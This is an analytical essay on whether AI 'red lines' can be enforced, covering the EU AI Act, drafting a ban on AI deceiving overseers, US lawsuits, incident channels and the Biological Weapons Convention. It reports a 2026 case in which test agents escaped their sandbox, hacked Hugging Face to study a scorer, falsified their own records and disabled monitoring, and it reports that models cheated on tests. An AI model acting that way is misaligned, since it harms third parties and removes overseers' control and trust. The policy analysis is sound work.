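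Fines for breaking Article 5 can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Enforcement has barely begun. In September 2026, Denmark's regulator announced its first completed inspections for banned practices, including inspections of telemarketing (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026)). No fine under Article 5 appears to be public, so there is little evidence yet of how well the bans deter anyone.

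The European Commission has separate powers over the general-purpose models behind products like chatbots. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate these models, restrict access to them and fine their makers up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a maximum fine of €600 million, compared with €1.4 billion under Article 5. The Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before these powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). In October, Euronews treated recent incidents at AI laboratories as the rules' first real test (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

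Article 5 also applies only when someone sells a system or puts it to use. The AI Act generally excludes research and testing before a product reaches the market. A deception ban with the same limit would miss experimental systems inside a laboratory, which may be more capable than anything on sale and may have fewer safeguards.

### Model laws

Campaigners behind the Global Call want lawyers to draft model legislation and matching treaty language that governments could adopt with few changes. The experts at the London meeting also favored model laws, which each country could adapt. They wanted regulators to coordinate their enforcement of existing laws on data protection, consumer protection and competition as well. They thought both approaches were more achievable than waiting for a universal treaty. But many warned that red lines could become "purely symbolic" without technical verification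 that regulators can enforce.

A model law needs more detail than a declaration. For example, governments could all agree to forbid runaway self-improvement without agreeing on how fast is too fast. In 2025, OpenAI's policy set one of its thresholds at AI producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anthropic's policy set the threshold at two years of average progress in one year. A legislature that copied OpenAI's number would permit much faster progress than one that copied Anthropic's, although both could say they were enforcing the same red line.

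The campaigners want the technical details to be easy to update, and they acknowledge that a badly chosen line could do harm. OpenAI once considered its GPT-2 model too dangerous to release in full, but the campaigners now think that banning models as capable as its successor, GPT-3, would probably have been a mistake. The EU puts some of the details in a code of practice, which is easier to revise than the AI Act itself. This approach works less well for criminal law, because people need to know what is forbidden before they act.

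Copying a treaty's wording can also make a law too broad. American prosecutors used the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention against a woman who had spread irritating chemicals on the doorknob and mailbox of her husband's lover. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that the statute did not cover her crime. A ban on AI "deception" could also be too broad if its drafters copied the Beijing statement's wording into a criminal code.

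### What American investigators can reach

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI because agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The suit relies on general laws that don't mention AI red lines. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unfair, unlawful and deceptive business practices, and its public nuisance law lets courts stop conduct that endangers the community. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions.

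*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes Bonta's allegation that the company's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". This closely resembles the conduct that the Beijing deception line forbids. But the court can decide the case without ruling on whether an AI system crossed a red line, because it will mostly be asking what the company knew, did and promised, which lawyers have a lot of practice at proving.

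California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). By November OpenAI had told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A treaty partner could not have compelled that admission, but every government can now read it in a public court filing.

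Bonta says that OpenAI answered his subpoenas in the investigation with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to describe all the incidents it knew of. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report and an independent one, that every major laboratory has found the same problem, and that it would keep sharing information with the Attorney General's office. No court has yet ruled on these claims, but a judge can order a company to hand over evidence and punish it for refusing, powers that a treaty partner usually lacks.

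The penalties may be too small to deter a large company. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000. If it instead counted every customer who was misled, the total would be much larger. Bonta also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, which could matter far more than the fines.

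The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic with similar tools. Its civil subpoenas run to more than 50 pages for each company and request documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News, which says the probe began in the summer (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Less than two weeks later, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to redesign its models (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety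 probe*).

Private groups can also go to court. In November 2026 the advocacy group Public Citizen and three other organizations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on what the companies and their leaders have said about the dangers of AI. For example, it cites Anthropic's warning, in the filing for its sale of shares, that an AI catastrophe might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. Securities law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks, and the plaintiffs are using this disclosure against Anthropic.

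Even a thorough investigation can't recover what nobody recorded. OpenAI says it learned of the attack on Hugging Face days later, when Hugging Face told it. Bonta also notes that OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring. If an agent did this without leaving a trace anywhere else, investigators would have no records to subpoena.

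A red line written into statute could add to the general laws used in these cases. A consumer protection case depends partly on what a company has promised, so a company can protect itself by promising less. The experts in London wanted regulators to hold AI companies to their own safety policies, but companies can rewrite those policies, unlike a statute. A statute could also make it illegal to keep running a deceptive system even if nobody had yet been harmed.

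### Drafting a ban on deception

Suppose a legislature started with this sentence:

> No person may operate an AI system that deceives its overseers.

The "person" would have to be a human or a company, since a court can't jail or fine software. Bonta takes the same view of existing law: "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (quoted in Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). But several parties might count as operating a system, including the company that built it, a business that rents it, and someone who runs a downloaded copy at home. It is also unclear whether individual managers would be liable. Bonta's complaint names OpenAI's foundation, its company, and up to 100 unidentified defendants, while the Florida Attorney General sued both OpenAI and its chief executive over harm to ChatGPT users. It probably makes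 sense to hold responsible whoever can switch the system off, because they can stop the violation.

The sentence does not require the company to have known or intended anything. If courts applied it literally, a company would break the law as soon as its system deceived someone, even if nobody could have known. This would penalize the most careful companies, as would a stigma on every reported breach. If the law required proof that the company knew, a company could avoid liability by not looking. American courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge in some cases, but prosecutors usually have to show that the defendant strongly suspected the truth and took steps to avoid confirming it. A recklessness standard would also cover a manager who ignored a clear warning without taking such steps.

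To prove a breach, prosecutors would need to know what the system told its overseers, what was true, and whether the difference was deception. A model that wrongly tells an engineer that some code works may have made a mistake. Courts usually infer a person's intentions from motives, messages and behavior, but experts disagree about whether an AI system has intentions at all. If legislators defined deception as any false statement that misleads an overseer, ordinary errors that misled an overseer would also be crimes.

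A red line against any AI system that deceives its overseers is too vague for criminal law. American courts can strike down a criminal statute that does not tell ordinary people what it forbids or that gives police and prosecutors too much discretion. "Deceives" and "overseers" would both need definitions. California came close to writing one in a 2025 law that requires large AI developers to report serious incidents, including a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The definition excludes tests designed to provoke this behavior and applies only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law requires developers to report such deception but doesn't ban the system.

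A second draft could concentrate on records and on what people do after a warning:

> Anyone who operates an AI system outside a controlled test commits an offense if they keep it running after learning that it has falsified, hidden or disabled records used to monitor it, or after recklessly ignoring strong evidence that it has.

Imagine that an agent deletes entries from a log on Monday. An engineer notices on Tuesday and tells a manager, who keeps the agent running until Friday to meet a deadline. Under the first draft, the company would be guilty on Monday, before anyone knew about the deletion. Under the second, the offense would begin on Tuesday, and prosecutors could prove it with a backup of the log, the engineer's message and the manager's reply. An employee could also report it without understanding how the model works.

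The second draft is much easier to enforce, but it covers less. A system that deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities has not altered any record, so its operator would not be liable even if the staff strongly suspected that the system had failed on purpose. The draft also misses deception that nobody discovers, and better wording can't fix that, because courts can enforce only what somebody can prove. Legislators would also have to say when the operator may switch the system back on, because a repair that stops it from deleting log entries might only have taught it to hide its behavior in another way.

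### Audits, exemptions and foreign courts

Legislators may prefer duties that an auditor can check, such as running certain tests and reporting incidents. But a company could run every required test, see an alarming result and carry on, and a ban would cover that decision. The second draft is also fairly easy to audit, because most of the evidence would be in logs and messages, though it would work best alongside a duty to keep those records. Legislators are right to be wary of the first draft, because it requires a court to decide whether a machine was being deceptive.

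The objection that governments will exempt themselves is harder to answer. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes. The experts in London expected governments and companies to cite national security and the race with China as reasons to accept superficial human oversight. Article IV of the BWC has no such exemption, but the Soviet Union still ran a secret germ weapons program. South Africa's apartheid government also had a chemical and biological weapons program. The program's head, Wouter Basson, later stood trial on charges including murder and fraud, and a court acquitted him in 2002.

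Defenders of domestic law can reply that private companies build most of today's leading AI systems, so a law that covers only companies would still apply to most of those systems. If a government relies on those companies, its secret program may use models, staff and computing power that the law covers. A statute without an exemption would also give an official or engineer a legal reason to refuse an order, although it would protect them only if the courts were willing to rule against the government. These replies are weaker if a government develops its own models or orders a company to work in secret.

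A foreign government may also doubt another country's courts because prosecutors may go easy on a national champion or pursue a company for political reasons. Anthropic warned investors that it would probably keep facing disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thinks the FTC's focus on the company seems to confirm this. A rival may read such a case as evidence of a political feud and learn little about whether the country takes its red line seriously. Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, so Americans would have even less reason to be reassured by a Chinese conviction or the lack of one.

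Still, a trial can be better evidence of a government's commitment than a diplomatic promise. A government that forces one of its leading companies to reveal embarrassing facts, pay a large fine or shut down a valuable system is giving up something it would probably rather keep. In an assurance game, where each side prefers restraint if it expects the other to show it too, even a modest rise in confidence can be enough to make restraint worthwhile. The reassurance would mostly concern commercial systems, though, and China would get more of it, because it can learn far more from American court records than the United States can learn from Chinese ones.

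## Does an agreed red line help governments act together after an incident?

A prosecution can take years, and it reaches only people and companies within one country's jurisdiction. After a serious AI incident, governments may have only days to decide whether to share what they know or press another country to shut something down. Supporters of red lines expect those decisions to go better if governments have already agreed on what counts as a breach.

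### What an agreement in advance could add

Suppose five governments are deciding whether to demand that a company switch off a system, and the demand works only if all five join. A government that joins gains 1 if the demand works and loses 1 if the demand fails, perhaps because joining angered an ally. A government that stays out neither gains nor loses. Joining is worthwhile only if the chance that all four others will join is above one half.

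Without an agreed standard, each government judges for itself whether the incident was bad enough. Suppose there are five governments, and each is 80 percent likely to think it was, independently of the others. For a government that is convinced, the chance that the other four are too is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent, so it will stay out. If an agreed line raises each government's likelihood to 95 percent, that chance rises to about 81 percent and the convinced government joins. The line makes the breach closer to common knowledge, so each government is surer that the others are convinced, even if none of them cares more about the incident.

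A line agreed in advance also means governments don't have to negotiate a standard during the crisis, when each can see which wording would suit its own companies. It gives leaders a public reason to act, which matters if the alternative is to cite secret intelligence. But governments still have to agree on the facts. If they don't, each may be no more confident that the others will act than it would be without a line.

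### Syria in 2013

On August 21, 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit rebel-held suburbs of Damascus. They killed hundreds of people, or more than 1,400 by the American government's count. A year earlier, President Barack Obama had said that moving or using "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons would cross a red line. When evidence of smaller attacks emerged in the spring of 2013, the United States responded mainly by promising the rebels more support, but the August attack was clearly large enough to cross the line.

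United Nations investigators, who were already in Damascus, confirmed in September that someone had used sarin on a relatively large scale, but their mandate did not allow them to say who. By then the British Parliament had voted against joining a military strike, and Obama was seeking approval from a doubtful Congress. Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead. The United States and Russia agreed on a plan 24 days after the attack, and by the following summer Syria had handed over about 1,300 metric tons of declared chemicals.

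The existing rules made this much easier. Gas had been taboo in war since before the Geneva Protocol, and even Russia, Syria's ally, blamed the rebels for the attack rather than defending it. The Chemical Weapons Convention already set out a procedure, so diplomats could ask Syria to join the convention and then speed up the usual timetable. The plan also didn't depend on settling who had fired the rockets, because Syria had to surrender its stocks either way.

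However, the same rules had existed in the spring and had not led anyone to disarm. The American threat to bomb Syria, which Obama never carried out, probably did more to persuade the Syrian government to give up its weapons. The attacks also continued. Syrian forces were using chlorine by 2014, and in 2017 they killed more than 80 people with sarin in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Later that year Russia vetoed an extension for the international team that had been identifying the attackers.

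### The gene-edited babies

The second precedent involved no threat of force. In November 2018, just before an international summit on gene editing in Hong Kong, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. He made the announcement after a journalist, rather than an inspector, found his records in a public registry of clinical trials.

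Other scientists had a standard to cite. The organizers of the previous summit, in 2015, had said it would be irresponsible to start such pregnancies until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. More than 100 Chinese scientists condemned He's experiment within about a day. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison. Chinese guidelines already prohibited what he had done but carried no criminal penalty, so prosecutors charged him with practicing medicine illegally. China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. When the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos too, Russia's health ministry called the idea premature.

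So a shared standard can lead to punishment without inspections. But China was punishing its own citizen, who was not running a program that the government needed, and no country had to confront another. The standard was also less clear than the reaction suggests, because an American scientific panel had said in 2017 that trials might be acceptable under strict conditions. Several American scientists knew about He's plans. Some objected to him privately but did not alert the authorities, and they had no obvious international body to tell.

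### The Hugging Face break-in

In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien describe the July 2026 break-in as the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved third party's systems entirely on their own. OpenAI had been testing its agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent has to hack into a piece of software and retrieve a string of data that proves it got in. The agents were not supposed to be able to reach the internet or one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises. Agents stuck on these found a way to leave messages for each other in an internal store of software packages.

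The evaluation group METR investigated the agents' behavior with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the flags without solving the exercises, but they believed an automated scorer would reject flags obtained by cheating. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked for cheating, so the agents gained nothing.

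Many agents recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A few held back, but none alerted a human, and METR found at most six that considered doing so. Agents also learned to falsify the record of their own actions. About 7 percent of the transcripts contain such falsifications, although the ones the investigators noticed were small tests. The agents did this to fool the scorer and only rarely reasoned about hiding from people.

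These findings have limits that a foreign government would notice. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, studied a period ending on July 13, and could not query the main model involved. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted in the text.

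Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and the company linked it to the attack the next day. By this account, OpenAI notified Hugging Face. OpenAI announced its role on July 21, locked away the main model, paused some training and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that it was important to start building tools to coordinate the pace of development "across labs and across countries", Fortune (2026) reports.

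Governments did less. A White House official said President Trump's technology adviser had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to a news report posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Lieu proposed a bipartisan bill on AI security within days. Two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, The Jerusalem Post reported that Democrats and some of Trump's supporters were blaming his ties to the technology industry for the limited response. In early August, the White House presented companies with a plan for overseeing powerful models that included no process for reporting incidents publicly (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)).

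A rule agreed in advance doesn't save much argument after an incident if its threshold is vague. The European Union already had the AI Act, but people disagreed about what it required. In October the EU's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). An Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident but may not cover future ones. Other lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI filed no formal report on a separate incident, and Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : OpenAI n'a pas signalé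 un incident de sécurité* (2026) notes that the Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be to require one.

The Chinese reaction was less hostile than it might have been. American models had refused to help Hugging Face analyze the attack because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers, so the company used a Chinese model. *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026), published by the state-run Global Times, quoted experts who called for international cooperation and criticized American technology restrictions. Keeping the discussion on cooperation might have been harder if the agents had broken into a Chinese company.

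### Did the agents cross a Beijing line?

No government had agreed to the Beijing scientists' five lines, so applying them to the events of July is hypothetical and gives no evidence that such lines would have worked.

| Beijing line | What the agents did | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying or improving itself | OpenAI describes no agent copying or retraining a model | Apparently not |
| Unduly increasing its power | Took passwords and administrator access that their tasks did not call for | Probably |
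| Helping design weapons of mass destruction | Nothing relevant | No |
| Carrying out serious cyberattacks | Gained deep access to Hugging Face's servers, with no published figure for losses | Arguably |
| Deceiving its overseers | Falsified parts of their records, mainly to fool a scorer | Unclear |

The case that the cyberattack line was breached is stronger than the known damage suggests, because the line prohibits an ability, whether or not it is used. METR describes an agent that had obtained a key with which it could have shut down or deleted working Hugging Face servers, but decided not to on ethical grounds. OpenAI could still reply that nobody has shown the agents could cause "serious" losses. The word "unduly" similarly weakens the line on power, though it's hard to see how breaking into another company could be justified.

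Britain's AI Security Institute may have provided the best evidence on the deception line. That same month, it said that every frontier model it had tested tried to cheat and that the models rarely admitted this when questioned, according to Al Jazeera's *How are companies, governments responding to the OpenAI hack?*. This is closer to misleading an overseer than most of what METR found, but it happened in tests and attracted much less attention.

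Nobody had the job of declaring a breach. OpenAI had the records but also a stake in whether a breach was found. Hugging Face could see only its own servers, and METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover the extent of the security damage. The American government could have investigated and announced a finding, but a rival government might not have believed it. A red line would therefore have needed a judge that governments had agreed on, with access to the records, and the United States would have had to let that judge examine one of its leading companies.

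A red line probably would not have prevented the break-in, since agents that ignored the limits of their task were unlikely to respect a treaty. But it might have led to an earlier warning. An OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, and a rule that specifically covered such behavior might have prompted someone to report it outside the company.

An agreed red line would have made the clearest difference after the incident. Because the attacker and the victim were both American companies, other governments could treat the incident as a domestic American matter. If the United States had accepted a red line against such attacks, those governments would have had grounds to ask what happened and what OpenAI was doing about it, though they would still have had little power to make the United States punish anyone.

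### A channel without a threshold

The United States and China agreed on an incident channel in September, two months after the break-in, though it isn't clear whether the break-in prompted the agreement. The Chinese statement was one page and light on detail, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later described the channel as a direct way for either government to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its models. EconoTimes found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert. It also cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one side might mistake a technical event for an attack.

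The United States and China have had a leaders' hotline since 1998 and a military one since 2008. American officials reportedly used the military line in 2020 to reassure China during a war scare, according to Lawfare. But a hotline doesn't help if one side refuses to talk, as China's defense minister did when he declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

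Two other incidents from 2026 show why the threshold matters. In June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics, though OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026) describes an unreported breakout in the spring that led to a hack of Wikipedia in Germany. If the Australian website had been Chinese and the American government had judged the incident too minor to mention, Chinese officials might have discovered the intrusion themselves and suspected American spies. But they might stop paying attention if the American government reported every minor intrusion.

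A red line could supply the missing threshold. The two governments might agree, for example, to send an alert whenever an AI system enters a computer network in the other country without the network operator's authorization. That would cover the Australian case, and officials would not have to estimate the damage first. But they would have to know about the incident, and the American government can't pass on a warning that its own companies have not given it. The National (2026) reported that it was unclear in July whether OpenAI had notified any federal agency before its announcement.

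### Criteria for sounding the alarm

Researchers have tried to write the thresholds that the governments left out. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs international coordination, only an alert, or no international response. The first two check that AI helped cause the incident and that it is not in an excluded category, such as military use. Under the third, governments would escalate immediately, without waiting for proof of harm, if a model has helped with weapons of mass destruction, someone has stolen its weights, or its developer has lost control of it. The other five cover patterns of related incidents, the severity of the harm, its spread across borders, whether it is reversible, and near misses.

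The third criterion works much like a set of red lines. It follows a World Health Organization rule that requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado explain that a developer may see its model give dangerous help without learning what the user did next. If the developer had to wait for confirmed harm before reporting, the warning could come too late.

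Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents. Five met the criteria for international coordination, two met those for an alert, and three met neither. The Hugging Face break-in was not among the ten, but it would probably qualify for immediate escalation as a loss of developer control. The trigger still leaves room for judgment, since another case of an AI agent acting against its developer's intentions warranted only an alert. One of the three incidents that met neither set of criteria involved military targeting, which was out of scope. Governments would find that exclusion convenient, but they may most need to hear about a rival's military AI.

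### Slow harm, disputed blame and empty lines

Some harm never produces an incident to report. Gomez and colleagues cite sexual deepfakes, which one chatbot produced at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. Each image might count as a moderate harm, but the total was severe. For continuous harms, they suggest setting a baseline and raising the alarm when the rate changes abnormally. This could work for deepfakes, which people can count. It's much harder to set a baseline for deception or for help with weapons, because nobody knows how much of either goes unnoticed.

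The Hugging Face break-in also built up gradually. By OpenAI's account, an agent left the first message for other agents on May 12. Another got onto the internet on May 26, and agents had administrator access to the package store by June 26. On July 4 their activity took the store out of service. OpenAI's security team repaired it, and testing resumed. The agents entered Hugging Face's servers on July 11. They arguably crossed the line on power seeking on almost any of these dates, but other governments had nothing to respond to until the companies made the incident public in the second half of July.

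Even when the harm is obvious, disagreement over who caused it is a problem. Defense One (2026) warns that AI agents could make it harder for countries to work out who is behind a cyberattack. In July it took five days for the public to learn who was responsible, and then only because OpenAI came forward. A government could also attack on purpose and claim that its agents had escaped. The Syrian deal suggests that governments could partly solve this by agreeing on a remedy that doesn't depend on blame. They could require anyone running a model linked to an attack to suspend it and hand over the records, whether or not the attack was deliberate. This would not help if nobody could identify the model.

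A line may also become less effective if governments ignore a breach. If they had agreed to the Beijing lines before July and then only monitored the situation, developers would have learned that crossing one has few consequences. In Syria, the attackers turned to chlorine, which the government did not have to surrender because it has ordinary industrial uses. For years, those attacks led to investigations and condemnation but no military response.

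Governments are less likely to back down if the agreed consequences are modest, such as notifying other countries within a day, suspending the system and letting outsiders read the records. OpenAI did something close to each of these in July and August without an international rule. A government could more credibly promise to require these steps than to cripple one of its leading companies. Even these steps would be much harder for a government to take if the escaped system belonged to its own armed forces.

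## Does an unverifiable ban create false assurance or displace better rules?

An incident at least shows governments that something has gone wrong, but an unverifiable ban usually produces no news, and critics worry about how governments will interpret that. Some fear that governments will overestimate how well their rivals are complying. Others fear that honest governments will give something up while cheats keep it, or that leaders who have signed a weak rule will lose interest in negotiating a strong one. Each of these can happen without the others. For example, a government that expects its rival to cheat might still give up a weapon it never wanted. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is the best historical test of all three fears, because it has never had inspectors and the Soviet Union broke it on a huge scale.

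### How much a signature should reassure

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a rival government will comply with a ban, and the rival then signs it. How much the signature should reassure the observer depends on how many violators would also sign. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the answer. Let *p* be the observer's original estimate, *a* the probability that a complier signs and *b* the probability that a violator signs. The probability of compliance after a signature is

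*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

Suppose 95% of compliers would sign (*a* = 0.95) and 90% of violators would too (*b* = 0.9), since they have little to lose if nobody will check. A signature then raises an observer's estimate that the signer will comply from 50% to only 51%. If the observer wrongly thinks that just 30% of violators would sign, the estimate rises to 76%. The difference of about 25 percentage points is the false assurance. It comes from underestimating how readily violators would sign, so an observer who understands that the signature is weak evidence isn't misled.

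A refusal to sign is more informative than a signature. In this example, 5 percent of compliers and 10 percent of violators refuse, so a refusal should lower the estimated probability of compliance from 0.5 to 0.33. Inspections would make signatures more informative, even before any took place, because some violators would refuse to sign for fear of getting caught. If inspections cut the share of violators who sign to 30 percent, a signature should raise the estimate from 0.5 to 0.76.

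Supporters of unverifiable rules can reply that false assurance harms only those who believe it. In the assurance game described earlier, restraint makes sense when the chance that the rival will also restrain is above 2/3. A government that estimates this chance at 0.51 races, and one that estimates it at 0.76 restrains. If the true figure is 0.51, restraint yields 2.05 on average and racing yields 2.51, so a government that restrains because it overestimated the chance loses 0.46. A government that would have made the same choice anyway loses nothing. The mistake can help if both sides make it, because then both restrain and each gets 4. It does harm against a rival that would race regardless of its beliefs, and the Soviet Union, with its germ weapons program, looks like that kind of rival.

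### Nixon and the treaty of 1972

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons program. Milton Leitenberg, an arms control scholar, calls the decision highly unusual and unexpected. His paper *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* reports that the Americans destroyed their stockpiles in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities to other work. The Nixon administration thought germ weapons had little military use for a country with nuclear weapons, and it also saw a political opportunity. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, Nixon made the announcement at Fort Detrick, the program's home, to get as much favorable publicity as possible and present himself as a peacemaker.

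Britain, which had already given up its own program, proposed a treaty banning biological weapons alone. Until then, diplomats had always negotiated over biological and chemical weapons together. The Soviet Union opposed the idea at first but changed its position in 1971 and settled the final wording with the United States. Leitenberg writes that the two countries deleted a ban on research and provisions for on-site verification from the British draft. His description may make the draft sound stronger than it was. Britain had said in 1968 that verifying such a ban was not technically possible, and its draft provided for investigating complaints rather than for routine inspections. American officials thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to accept any on-site verification for chemical or biological weapons, according to Cross (2021).

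When Nixon sent the Biological Weapons Convention to the Senate in August 1972, he said it would "enhance the security of the United States and the world community", as the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012) records. In private he called it a "jackass treaty" that meant nothing. He told an aide that if anyone used germs against the United States, "we'll nuke 'em". A citizen who heard only the public statement would have had good reason to think the president trusted the treaty.

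### The Soviet violation

According to Leitenberg, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its germ weapons program at the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the BWC in April 1972. Once the treaty took effect in March 1975, the program violated it. All this time, the Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official documents.

By Leitenberg's count, the program came to include 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. The military ran some, and the ministries of health and agriculture ran others. Biopreparat, a new organization that appeared to be civilian, did much of the work. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues put its workforce at more than 50,000 in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024). A satellite photograph of such a site would have revealed little about whether it was used for weapons, since the Soviet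 Union also needed ordinary vaccines and medicines.

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a military accident, but several Western scientists found the meat story plausible well into the 1980s. One was the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had encouraged the Nixon administration to give up germ weapons. He later led the research that disproved the story, showing in 1994 that most of the victims had been downwind of the military site on a single day. So a well-informed supporter of the Biological Weapons Convention could see a serious warning sign and still not conclude that the Soviet Union was cheating.

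The full size of the Soviet program became known only after insiders defected, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the program's main laboratories, defected to Britain in October 1989. Ken Alibek, the deputy chief of Biopreparat, went to the United States in 1992. Soviet President Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the program existed, but Leitenberg reports that Politburo documents show he knew about it. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to it in 1992.

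Pasechnik defected more than fourteen years after the treaty took effect. An event with a 5 percent chance of happening each year has about an even chance of happening within fourteen years. In the repeated game described earlier, a detection rate slightly above 5 percent per round was enough to deter a patient government. We can't infer the real rate from one case, but the Soviet leaders evidently weren't deterred. They may have expected the secret to last, or thought that exposure would do them little harm. They may also have believed that the Americans were cheating, in which case they would have seen no American restraint to lose by being caught.

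### Did anyone trust the treaty?

Nixon gave up biological weapons more than two years before he signed the treaty, when the Soviet Union had promised nothing in return, so the treaty did not trick the United States into disarming. He didn't think much of the treaty after signing it, and American intelligence agencies weren't especially afraid of a Soviet germ attack. The United States did disarm while the Soviet Union cheated and expanded its program, but it gave up a weapon it considered nearly useless and kept a nuclear arsenal that could answer any attack.

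People with no access to secret intelligence were more trusting. In *Read an excerpt from Annie Jacobsen's Biological War*, Jacobsen (2026) quotes one person recalling, "We believed, somewhat naively, that there was a treaty that everyone held to". She calls this belief wishful thinking. In the same passage, Alibek describes how his country joined the convention while stockpiling the forbidden weapons.

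It's hard to say how much harm this misplaced trust did. If scientists and legislators think a danger has gone, they may see less reason to pay for vaccines, disease monitoring or spies. Small countries without foreign intelligence services had even less information than American scientists did. But nobody exploited this trust to launch a germ attack, so the harm was mostly a risk that governments and the public didn't know they were running. That risk was serious. By Leitenberg's account, the Soviet Union built at least seven or eight plants and kept them ready for large-scale production in case a major war was coming, and Europe would have been the main target.

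A false belief that a rival is obeying an AI ban could last just as long, but it might do harm sooner. American generals had a fallback if the Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention. A government that slowed its AI research because it trusted a rival's promise might have no fallback if the rival used the time to gain a decisive lead. The danger is smaller for rules that a government would want to follow anyway, such as a ban on chatbots helping strangers design pathogens.

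### What Soviet officials believed about the Americans

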